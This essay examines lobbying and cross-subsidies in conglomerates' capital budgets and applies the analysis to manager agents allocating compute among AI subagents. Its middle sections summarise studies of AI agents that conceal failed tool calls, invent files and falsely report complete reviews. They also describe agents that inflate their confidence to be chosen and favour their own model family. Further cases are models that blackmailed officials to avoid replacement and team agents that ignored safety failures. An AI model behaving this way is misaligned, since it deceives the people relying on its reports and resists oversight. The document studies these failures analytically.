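That changes if managers enjoy controlling capital whether or not it produces much. Suppose controlling *c* units gives either manager a private benefit of 0.1√*c*, and both have outside options worth 0.35, which they did nothing to obtain. With the best split, 1 and 9, their private benefits are 0.10 and 0.30, so the chief executive has to pay wages of 0.25 and 0.05 to keep them.

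Moving one unit to the weak division raises its manager's private benefit by 0.041 and lowers the other manager's by only 0.017, because he already has so much capital. This saves her 0.024 in wages, which is more than her 0.010 share of the lost output. Her best choice is a split of 2 and 8. Capital moves from the strong division to the weak one, much as it did before, although nobody has lobbied. Finding such a transfer in a real company would therefore not show that lobbying had caused it.

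Capital can also move from the weak division to the strong one, because a manager in a thriving industry may get better offers than one in a declining industry. If private benefits are again a tenth of output, and the strong manager has an offer worth 0.92 while the weak manager has none, the chief executive would raise the strong division's capital from 9 units to about 9.4 and leave the weak one with 0.6.

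Scharfstein and Stein argue that the manager of a strong division usually gets so much from running a large and profitable operation that he is unlikely to leave, even if he can find outside offers more easily. They accept that their conclusion that weak divisions gain reverses if strong managers' advantage in finding offers is large enough. Their model is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why a self-interested boss rewards managers with capital than as proof that weak divisions always gain.

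### Managers with ties to the chief executive

Researchers can't easily observe lobbying, so they have studied whether managers with more influence get more capital. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) collected data by hand on division managers at large American companies in the S&P 500, including whether each manager had a social tie to the chief executive through a previous employer, a university or a non-profit organisation.

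Managers with such a tie got 9.2 percent more capital, or about $5.3 million a year, after accounting for the division's size, performance and investment opportunities, and for signs of the manager's ability. Ties to the chief financial officer or the board had only a weak effect. Formal influence, such as seniority or a board seat, had no significant effect.

Connected managers might get jobs in divisions that were already well funded, rather than receive favourable treatment afterwards. To separate the two explanations, Duchin and Sosyura looked at changes of chief executive. A division manager may gain or lose a connection when the chief executive changes while still running the same division, so a change in funding can't be due to fixed traits of the manager or the division. They estimate that extra capital after a manager's appointment accounts for about twice as much of the effect as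 the appointment itself.

Some managers might also have become friends with the chief executive because they received more capital, since this may lead them to spend more time together. In an earlier draft, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) found similar results after excluding every tie that had formed while the manager was at the company.

Extra capital for connected managers isn't necessarily wasteful, because a chief executive may know more about a friend's division or have better reason to believe what he tells her. Duchin and Sosyura found evidence of both favouritism and better information. In companies with weak governance, where shareholders had less control over management, connections were associated with lower company value and with investment that responded less to opportunities. In companies that outsiders found hard to assess, as measured by the spread and errors of analysts' earnings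 forecasts, connections were associated with higher value and better-directed investment. The result for weakly governed companies fits the model well, because the chief executive's own conflict of interest makes the managers' influence harmful.

*Protecting Your Friends* finds that connections also play a strong role in which division managers leave and which are promoted. It raises the same two explanations, that chief executives may judge their friends too kindly or may work better with them.

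Some division managers may receive more capital because they are more able, not because they lobby better. Benz, Demerjian and colleagues (2023) measured the ability of division managers in a larger group of American companies, the S&P 1,500. More able managers received substantially more capital, particularly in companies with better governance, and the extra capital made those companies more valuable. Duchin and Sosyura controlled for signs of ability, such as the division's performance and the manager's education, but these measure it imperfectly.

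### Eight windfalls in one conglomerate

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) examines when influence matters within a single company, a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees. It uses internal accounts of planned and actual investment in 20 business units from 2002 to 2006. Over that period, 43 people ran the units.

Unit heads at the conglomerate began proposing investments in January, and negotiations continued through several rounds until the executive board approved the next year's budgets in October or November. Large projects then needed another approval, for which the unit had to calculate whether the project was worth more than it cost. Reputation and past performance also counted.

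Glaser and colleagues built six measures of a unit head's power. Some came from public records, such as how long the unit head had worked at the company and whether they had gone to the same university as the chief executive. Others came from a survey that asked, for instance, whether the unit head had lunch with the division head or dropped in at headquarters to say hello.

None of these measures had a detectable effect on planned budgets, which followed growth prospects and profitability. But nearly all the units asked for more than they needed. Actual investment fell short of the approved budget more than 80 percent of the time, whether or not the unit had a powerful head. Because of this padding, the company sets aside money it doesn't use, and headquarters lacks an accurate estimate of what each unit needs.

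The padding became useful when headquarters had unexpected cash. The company sold stakes in other businesses eight times, raising an average of €938 million in each of the six quarters with a sale. The unit heads had not planned for this money, and most of the stakes were in businesses unrelated to theirs. The study uses the same idea as Blanchard and colleagues' research on lawsuit awards, which Lopez-de-Silanes co-wrote, but follows the money inside the company.

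Only about a fifth of the money went into internal investment, and a unit head's influence affected how much the unit got. After a typical windfall, a unit increased its investment by 2 percent of the normal quarterly rate if its head ranked at the 25th percentile for career standing in the company, and by 39 percent if its head ranked at the 75th. The other measures of power gave similar or larger differences.

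Managers told Glaser and colleagues that headquarters approved projects more readily when it had plenty of cash. Some added that the company did not want to hold so much cash that it attracted activist shareholders. Units also had more reason to hurry after a windfall because any of them could compete for it, whereas money left over from one unit's regular budget wasn't available to the others. Because the units had padded their budgets, they could usually spend more without exceeding them.

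It is hard to argue that headquarters gave powerful managers more money just because they were better managers. The measures of power did not predict sales growth, and the effect of power on funding remained after Glaser and colleagues allowed for two signs of ability, a degree from an elite university and a seat on another company's board. According to the abstract of the published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), the more powerful managers overinvested and their units later performed worse.

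The study supports the claim that influence can misdirect capital, but it tests only part of Scharfstein and Stein's model. It measures managers' standing and friendships, while managers in the model get their bargaining power from being able to leave. It also doesn't directly compare strong and weak divisions. Powerful unit heads did not run more profitable units, and if anything their units had poorer investment prospects, so the extra money probably didn't go to the strongest parts of the company. The evidence comes from one company and six windfall quarters, and fewer than half of the unit heads answered the survey.

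### What executives say about it

For *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015) surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and 500 chief financial officers of US companies, and about 800 executives in Europe and Asia.

Companies said they ranked projects by net present value, the value of a project's future cash flows in today's money minus its cost. They also considered when the cash would arrive, the reputation of the division's manager and senior management's "gut feel". In an earlier version of the survey results, which Duchin and Sosyura cite, the chief executive's opinion of the manager was the second most important factor after net present value.

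Corporate politics and a preference for spreading capital evenly mattered more in Europe and Asia than in the United States. The difference may partly reflect what executives are willing to admit. Graham and colleagues caution that surveys may measure beliefs instead of actions and that executives may give the answers they think researchers want. Few chief executives would want to admit that they favour their friends, so the survey probably understates favouritism. Relying on a manager's reputation isn't necessarily political, because his record is useful information about his next project.

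Senior managers seem to know that division managers may distort what they report. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* surveys chief financial officers and finds that senior managers design budgeting to counteract this, with layers of approval, reporting requirements and pay schemes. They still rely heavily on their own judgement of division managers' abilities, and a substantial part of the capital budget doesn't need their approval. Such controls may explain why the conglomerate's unit heads could pad their planned budgets but could not use personal influence to get larger ones. The windfalls arrived after planning had ended, and headquarters had no comparable procedure for dividing them.

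## Whether subagents distort what the manager agent hears

Division managers lobby for capital because they gain from having it, and lobbying can work because headquarters depends on them. A manager agent depends much less on any one subagent, but it still allocates compute partly based on its subagents' reports, which can mislead it even when no subagent has goals of its own.

### What a subagent would need in order to lobby

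In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the weak division's manager has bargaining power because he can leave. A subagent launched for one task has no other job to go to, so the manager agent never has to offer it extra compute to stay. Replacing it is usually easy too, because the manager agent can launch another copy of the same model and lose only the work already done. That loss is larger if the subagent has spent a long time reading documents, and larger still if its successor can't understand its notes.

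A subagent needs less to persuade the manager agent than to bargain with it. It only has to benefit from a larger budget and know something the manager agent can't easily check. It benefits if its training rewarded finishing tasks and ignored how much compute it used.

Most subagents also last only as long as their task, so they can't build a reputation or hold out for a better offer next time. But the system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* gives them one chance to influence the manager agent, which decides whether a subagent that has used up its budget may continue. The subagent's own account of its progress is an obvious basis for that decision.

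How closely a subagent resembles a division manager depends on what kind of subagent it is. The entries below are inferences from how each arrangement works, not measurements:

| | Short-lived copy of one model | Specialist with lasting memory | Separately trained agent | Another vendor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from a larger budget | If training ignored the cost of compute | If training ignored the cost of compute | If its reward ignores the rest of the team | The vendor does, if it charges by use |
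| Outside option | None | None | None | The vendor has other customers |
| Costly to replace | Rarely | Yes, if nobody else has its knowledge | Yes, if a substitute needs training | Depends on the contract and on rivals |
| Lasts long enough to bargain | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | The vendor does |
| Knows things the manager can't cheaply check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially if the vendor hides its workings |

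The last column is probably the closest match to a company. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a blog post on legal liability for AI agents, notes that the specialist agents in such systems often come from different companies. In that case, it is the vendor that wants a larger budget, and it can train or instruct its agent to seek one.

Copies of one model are likely to share the same faults, which changes how much exaggeration harms the user. In the earlier example of the weak and strong subagents, suppose the manager agent believes each subagent's report of its own productivity, and a subagent that exaggerates reports twice the true figure.

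| Who exaggerates | Weak / strong | Total compute | True output | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 / 9 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak subagent only | 4 / 9 | 13 | 11 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 4 / 36 | 40 | 20 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

When both subagents exaggerate equally, the strong one still gets nine times as much as the weak one, which is the right ratio, but the total quadruples and the user gains nothing. Capping the total at 10 units would fix this. If only the weak subagent exaggerates, however, the manager would give it about 3.1 units instead of 1 even with the cap. The main risk with a team of identical copies is therefore an inflated total, while a mixed team may also get the wrong split.

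### The argument from principals and agents

Rauba and colleagues argue that subagents will have information their supervisor lacks, because each subagent gets its own instructions and tools and reads material that no other agent reads. To know everything its subagents know, the supervisor would have to read all their documents, tool calls and reasoning. But a language model can only read a limited amount at once and tends to lose track of details in long texts. Reading all of it would also remove much of the benefit of delegating.

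This creates two problems familiar from economics. The first is adverse selection, in which an agent, before getting the job, hides what it is like, for example by overstating its abilities. The second is moral hazard, in which the agent hides what it does once it has the job, such as skipping part of the work.

Neither problem causes much harm unless the subagent also has different goals from its supervisor. For evidence of such conflicts, Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models from several developers blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The models avoided such behaviour only when they faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat to their continued operation. The models deceived humans, and Rauba and colleagues describe the extension to AI supervisors as forward-looking. A subagent fixing a bug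 for a manager agent usually has no conflicting goal, so the argument about goals is weaker than the argument about information.

One objection is that economic models assume agents consistently pursue their own interests. Rauba and colleagues reply that this assumption fits AI agents better than it fits people, because developers train AI agents to optimise an objective. But a trained model may just keep the habits that earned its reward.

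Another objection is that better monitoring could remove the difference in information. Rauba and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably read a model's intentions from its internal computations, and that monitoring takes resources in any case. They are right about intentions, but many useful checks don't involve them. For example, a subagent's log of tool calls usually shows whether it opened a file, and a simple program can search that log, whereas a company's headquarters has no comparable record of how a division manager spent the year.

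Other researchers have built similar formal models. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) describes a controller that sets a quality target and a cost incentive. Another agent responds by choosing how much context and how many tools to use. Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* studies a designer who chooses the number of agents together with their rewards. Both papers address how to manage agents that respond to incentives, but they don't provide evidence that subagents have interests of their own.

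A subagent can mislead its manager without a conflict of interest, because it may be mistaken or training may have given it a habit of making work sound finished. It is lobbying only if it slants its report to get something, such as more compute. Changing what the subagent stands to gain should show whether it is lobbying, because a lobbying subagent would adjust its report, while one that was mistaken or had the habit would report much the same thing.

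### Mistakes and silence

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It seems to have recognised a familiar argument and mistakenly reported that instead of what was on the page. A manager agent that read only the report would find nothing wrong.

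A manager agent can also be misled by what it doesn't hear. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that it should catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. In another task, they built a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views.

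Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. The table shows how far they fell short, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught and of recommended articles free of misinformation:

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so using a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer.

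To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model search the transcripts for particular behaviours. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored the problem, and others argued that it didn't need fixing or that a colleague should deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in emergencies.

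Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 percent on the news task, a share that was not statistically significant. The explanation is therefore convincing for the sepsis task and much less so for the news task. Even the larger figure doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them without controlling them.

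These agents had a common goal, and none was competing for resources. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned job. But if each coder checks only its own part, the manager may never learn that the whole program fails, and would then have no reason to spend more compute on fixing it.

On the sepsis task, requiring coders to report safety concerns to the project manager didn't close the gap. A coder who never runs the finished program has little to report. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap either, though a group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The basic team had no way to exchange messages, so its design probably explains part of the subagents' silence.

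The most reliable solution was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. With both measures, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task, and came within a few points on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. On ten further tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, a similar combination also worked best for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap between teams and single agents on those tasks.

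An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found the same general pattern. Across 12 tasks, teams achieved more of their business goals than individual agents did but behaved less ethically or safely. Both studies used tasks that set safety against business goals, and *Aligning AI Teams* tested only Claude models, so the gap may be a different size in other work or with other developers' models.

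### Work reported but not done

Agents also report work they haven't done. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked because of problems such as a broken tool or a missing file. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the share of runs in which the agent answered without mentioning the failure ranged from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. Some agents invented a file and presented it as the one they had failed to download.

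Guo and colleagues found that strict output formats and jobs with several parts made such concealment much more frequent. This may matter for manager agents, which often require short reports in a fixed format so that the reports can be combined. A subagent can more easily leave out that it couldn't open a file when the form has no space for that information.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were designed to block them. Smyth and colleagues tested newer models on reviews that they could complete. In each of five scenarios, an agent had to review between 100 and 519 files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. A program used the agent's tool calls to identify which files the agent had opened, counting a file if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. A language model then compared that result with the agent's final report.

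Across 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened 67.9 percent of the time. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. One agent claimed to have read "all 221 modules" after opening 175 files, and one of the files it skipped contained a defect that its review missed.

A further experiment tested what happens when a manager agent has to use subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran six models 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half of the runs and requiring them in the rest:

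| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects found | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Subagents improved the reviews and reduced the total number of misleading reports. But when a review was still incomplete, the user was less likely to hear about it. This may be partly because subagents finished many of the reviews, which changed which ones were left incomplete.

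This experiment measured what the manager agent told the user, not what the subagents told the manager. A manager that claims a full review may be repeating a subagent's false claim, or it may never have asked what the subagents read. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

A manager agent that judges success from a subagent's report may be easy to fool. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false claims of success on two benchmarks. On one of them, which tests agents on personal apps, systems that explicitly announced when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures. Language models that judged the runs tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. A manager agent has much the same task when it reads a subagent's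 closing message.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful. If the grader sees only the final answer, a convincing summary of half the work can score better than an honest one. OpenAI gave this explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. Another possibility is that, during training, models nearly always finished the work they reported, so they never had to learn the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished.

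Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. The false reports are well established, and training is a plausible but unproven cause. If training is the cause, subagents should make false reports too, since they are often copies of the same models.

Pressure to report success can also produce false reports. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, an agent recognised that it had not confirmed that a set of login credentials had been cancelled, but it reported the job complete because its instructions urged it to report success. A manager agent that presses its subagents for good news might get similar false reports.

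### Overstating confidence to be chosen

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether agents change their reports when something is at stake. Six agents searched the web to answer each of 200 queries. Each reported how likely its material was to be relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system used material only from the two agents that reported the highest figures. The researchers held each agent's material and initial estimate fixed, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs.

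When the agents learned that being selected would benefit them, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, compared with a neutral request to report it again. Of the agents that would otherwise have missed the cutoff, 95.8 percent crossed it. Only the payoff had changed, so this looks like strategic exaggeration rather than error or a fixed habit.

Zhou and colleagues then added a reward for accuracy, which reduced the average increase to 0.070. Even so, 51.6 percent of the agents that should have missed the cutoff still crossed it, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration and is therefore small for small exaggerations. For example, an agent whose honest figure is 0.60 but who needs 0.65 to be selected loses an expected 0.0025 in reward by adding 0.05, so it benefits from exaggerating if selection is worth more than that. Payment rules that cancelled the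 benefit of being selected removed most of the distortion.

The experimenters gave the agents their only reason to exaggerate. The agents were also competing to have their material used, not asking for compute. The experiment shows that language models will inflate a report when their instructions make it worthwhile, but not that subagents have such a motive in ordinary use. A developer could create that motive by accident, for instance by rewarding subagents during training for how often the manager picks their work.

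### Favouring one's own model

Even if every subagent reports honestly, the manager agent may judge some of them too kindly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked each set of eight answers without being told which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a good answer isn't mistaken for favouritism.

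All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average, in lists whose average position is 4.5, so they can't all have been right. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions. The models were probably responding more to a familiar style or kind of reasoning than to a name.

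Favouritism is well documented in some models, but other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to models from their own families after controlling for quality, but Llama and Mistral models did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse favouritism with real differences in quality.

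These studies are about judging finished answers, which is only part of a manager agent's job. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that manager agents gave subagents from their own model family a share of tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split, and often acted on advice that another subagent had contradicted. Some of that preference may be sensible, since a manager may know better how to instruct a model like itself. Economists have the same difficulty telling favoritism from good judgment when chief executives give more capital to managers they know.

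If every subagent is a copy of the manager's own model, favouritism can't change the allocation much, because all of them benefit equally. It could still lead the manager to accept poor work or overestimate what another copy would add. In a mixed team, it could shift compute from a strong outside model to a weaker one related to the manager's, creating a cross-subsidy without any lobbying.

Ansari and colleagues also found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better. Longer answers may be more complete, and doctors had not finished checking the rankings. But a subagent with more compute can write a longer report, so a manager agent that rewards length might keep giving more compute to whichever subagent already has the most.

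## What capital flows inside companies show about subsidies to weak divisions

Outsiders can't observe a cross-subsidy directly. A company's accounts show how much each main division invested, but not what the last dollar earned there or what it would have earned in another division. Economists have looked for indirect signs since the 1990s and found many, but they disagree about whether the signs come from subsidies or from poor measurement.

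### Comparing divisions with independent companies

The usual test compares a division with stand-alone companies in the same industry, since these have no other divisions to support or to draw on. Most researchers measure investment opportunities with Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A q of 1.5 means investors value each dollar of assets at $1.50, so expanding looks worthwhile, while a q of 0.7 suggests new assets would be worth less than they cost. A division has no share price of its own, so researchers assign it the typical q of the stand-alone companies in its industry.

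Suppose stand-alone companies in a high-q industry invest 12 percent of their assets a year, and those in a low-q industry invest 4 percent. A conglomerate with a division in each industry invests 9 percent of the stronger division's assets and 7 percent of the weaker one's. It still favours the stronger division, but by 2 percentage points instead of 8. Researchers read the smaller difference as a sign that money has moved from the stronger division to the weaker one.

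Another test compares how much a division's investment depends on the whole company's cash and on its own cash. In an efficient internal capital market, where headquarters pools the divisions' earnings, the company's cash should matter much more. Maksimovic and Phillips (2006) survey both kinds of test in *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*. Their own research finds that conglomerates mostly allocate capital well, so they have a side in the dispute.

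### Oil companies after the price fell

In 1986 the price of oil fell by more than half. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the fall to test whether divisions depend on each other's money, looking at 26 oil companies with about 40 divisions in other businesses. The companies cut their non-oil investment significantly compared with the industry median, although a bad year for oil should not have affected those divisions much if they had funded their own investment. The cuts fell mainly on divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

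Lamont concluded that the companies had less cash to spend and that the shortage affected every division. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, checked the companies' finances and found that most were rich in cash. According to Maksimovic and Phillips's account, more than half of them bought back shares in 1986, many raised their dividends, and their cash holdings grew substantially.

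Schnure's evidence makes a shortage of cash an unlikely explanation for most of the cuts. It counts less against the idea that oil profits had previously supported weak businesses, which matches Jensen's account of how oil companies spent their surplus. Executives may have used the bad year to reconsider businesses they should have questioned earlier. Still, 40 divisions of companies in one industry are a small sample, and the episode can't show how common such subsidies are.

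### Small divisions and large ones

Shin and Stulz (1996), in *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, used a much larger sample of about 3,000 companies between 1980 and 1992. They compared each company's smallest division with its largest. The table covers companies with at least five divisions. It shows how much more a division invested the following year, per $100 of its own assets, when cash flow was higher by $10 per $100 of assets:

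| | Extra cash earned by the division itself | Extra cash earned by the other divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest division | $0.21 (not significant) | $0.44 |
| Largest division | $0.65 | $0.01 (not significant) |

Average net investment in the full sample was about $3 per $100 of assets, so 44 cents is a noticeable change. The smallest division's budget depended on how well the rest of the company was doing, but its own earnings had no detectable effect on it.

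This shows that headquarters moves money, but not that it does so badly. If headquarters favored divisions with good prospects, the smallest division should have received more when its industry had good prospects, but Shin and Stulz found no support for that. They also tested Jensen's theory, which predicts that an executive who wants growth will expand elsewhere when the main business has plenty of cash but poor prospects, so the smallest division should grow. They found no convincing evidence of that either.

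The results best fitted what Shin and Stulz call bureaucratic rigidity, in which each division's share of the capital budget stays roughly the same from year to year. Every division's budget then rises in the company's good years and falls in its bad ones. A weak division can therefore receive too much even if nobody lobbies for it or wants a larger company.

The published version, *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?* (1998), covers divisions in general, not just the smallest and largest. A division's investment depended on the other divisions' cash, but significantly less than on its own. This dependence on other divisions' cash was no stronger for divisions with better investment opportunities than the rest of the company. Headquarters apparently shared some of the money without directing it to the best uses.

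### Does the money reach the weak divisions?

David Scharfstein, who helped develop the lobbying model, tested its main prediction on 165 conglomerates from 1979. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (1998), he found that divisions in high-q manufacturing industries tended to invest less than their stand-alone peers, and those in low-q industries tended to invest more. The pattern was stronger in small divisions and, as the model implies, in companies whose managers owned little of the stock.

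By 1994, only 53 of these 165 conglomerates were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold their unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and other companies had acquired nearly all of the remaining 57. After refocusing, the 55 companies invested more like their stand-alone peers. Their earlier pattern may have been a mistake that they corrected, but the change in their businesses also changed their investment opportunities, which could also explain the shift.

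Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, proposed a different reason for transfers. In their model, a division can cooperate with the others or try to gain by harming them, for instance by damaging a brand they share. Headquarters gives a weaker division extra capital so that it has more to gain from cooperating. The model predicts that transfers from better divisions to weaker ones become more likely as the divisions become more unequal. When divisions have similar resources and opportunities, it predicts that money flows to the better ones.

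To test this on American companies, Rajan and colleagues had to infer the transfers. They measured how much more each division invested than its stand-alone peers, then subtracted the company's average excess, because a conglomerate might raise money more easily and so invest more in every division. Suppose two equally large divisions invest 2 and 4 percentage points more than their peers. The average excess is 3, so they would count one point as a transfer from the first division to the second, even though both outinvest their peers.

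The test covered nearly 14,000 yearly company records from 1980 to 1993. Conglomerates invested more in divisions with good opportunities than in those with poor ones. But in companies with more unequal divisions, on average, good divisions received too little investment and poor ones too much.

The details fit Scharfstein and Stein's lobbying model less well. As inequality among divisions increased, those with above-average resources lost investment and those with below-average resources gained it, whether their opportunities were good or poor. Small divisions with good prospects gained investment, although the lobbying model implies they should have lost it. The direction of the transfers depended on a division's resources as well as its weakness, so the transfers might also reflect a habit of evening out budgets.

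Later evidence casts further doubt on the idea of a subsidy. Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010), in *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, compared conglomerates' unrelated divisions with stand-alone companies of similar size, age and profitability in the same industry and year. The divisions' investment again responded less to q, but the difference came from divisions in high-q industries, which invested too little. Ahn, in *Efficiency of the internal capital markets and corporate spinoff decision*, studied companies that later spun off a division and found little evidence that their low-q divisions overinvested or received money from the others.

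If strong divisions invest too little but weak ones don't invest too much, the strong divisions aren't subsidizing the weak ones. The money must have gone somewhere else, or the company never raised it. Headquarters might have been slow to notice good opportunities. That would be a failure of the internal capital market, but lobbying by weak divisions wouldn't explain it.

### Why a lower share price proves little

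If conglomerates waste capital, investors should value them less. Two studies from the 1990s, by Lang and Stulz and by Berger and Ofek, valued each division as if it were a typical stand-alone company in its industry, added up the values and compared the total with what investors paid. Berger and Ofek found that conglomerates were worth 13 to 15 percent less than the sum of their parts between 1986 and 1991. This gap, which economists call the diversification discount, was larger in conglomerates that invested heavily in industries with a very low q.

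The discount varies widely between companies. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Rajan and colleagues, reports an average discount of 9.6 percent in their data, though some conglomerates sold at a premium. Companies with more unequal divisions had larger discounts.

A discount can arise even when every investment benefits shareholders, because these comparisons use ratios such as market value to assets. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and a market value of 150, for a ratio of 1.5. It then spends another 20 on a project worth 24. Shareholders gain 4, but the ratio falls to 174/120, or 1.45. A company that accepts every worthwhile project will therefore look worse than one that accepts only the most profitable ones.

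Companies that diversify may also differ from others before they do so. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (2002) studied 356 mergers and found that the acquired companies were already selling at a discount. An acquirer that buys such a company will be valued below the industry benchmark even if it runs the company no worse than before. This effect explained most of the discount that followed the mergers.

When Campa and Kedia (2002) tried to separate the effect of diversification from the characteristics of companies that choose it, the discount on diversified companies always shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga (2004) examined 167 cases of diversification, comparing the companies with similar ones that did not diversify, and found no detectable effect on value. In another study, she used government records of individual business sites instead of the divisions that companies report, and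 found that diversified companies traded at a significant premium. Maksimovic and Phillips suggest that this may be because the stand-alone companies in those records were smaller and less productive.

Lamont and Polk (2002) reached the opposite conclusion by studying changes that companies had not chosen. They measured how much typical investment rates differed across a company's industries. When industry trends alone pushed those rates further apart, the company's relative value fell. Villalonga objects that this measures differences between a company's industries, not the number of industries it is in. But those differences are arguably what matters for cross-subsidies, since transfers between identical divisions would do little harm.

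The discount alone is therefore poor evidence of misallocation. Lamont and Polk's result is harder to dismiss, but it also concerns company value and doesn't show which division received the money.

### When the measure of opportunity is wrong

The tests that do look at individual divisions rely heavily on q, and the q researchers assign to a division can be badly wrong. Companies choose how to group their activities into divisions for reporting. Villalonga found that in more than 80 percent of cases, the detailed industry code in the standard database did not match the division's largest line of business.

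Random errors in measuring q make investment look less responsive to q than it is. Suppose a division invests an extra 4 cents per dollar of assets when its true q rises by 1. If half the variation in the researcher's estimate of q is noise, an ordinary regression will show about 2 cents. For a stand-alone company, the researcher can use the company's own market value, so the result should stay closer to 4. The conglomerate will therefore seem to neglect its opportunities even if it responds to them as its peers do.

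Whited (2001), in *Is It Inefficient Investment that Causes the Diversification Discount?*, corrected for this with a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in q is noise, and found no evidence of inefficient allocation. Divisions' response to q no longer differed significantly from that of stand-alone companies. The divisions' dependence on their own and other divisions' cash was no longer significant either.

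Whited's result seriously challenges the earlier studies, including Shin and Stulz's and Scharfstein's, but it doesn't prove that conglomerates allocate capital well. The correction depends on a particular model of the errors, and a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

Divisions can also differ systematically from the companies that researchers compare them with. In the earlier lobbying example, the best split of 10 units gave the weak division 1 and the strong one 9, but the chief executive gave them 2.25 and 7.75. A loyal chief executive would choose that same split if the weak division were better than its industry and the strong one slightly worse, producing 1.5√*c* instead of √*c* and about 2.78√*c* instead of 3√*c*. A researcher who assumed that both divisions were typical of their industries would wrongly conclude that the weak one was being subsidized.

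Chevalier (2004), in *What Do We Know About Cross-subsidization?*, found evidence of this problem in real companies. She examined how pairs of companies that merged across industries between 1980 and 1995 had invested before the merger. Their investments already showed patterns that other researchers had attributed to cross-subsidies, even though the companies still had separate budgets and could not have been subsidising each other.

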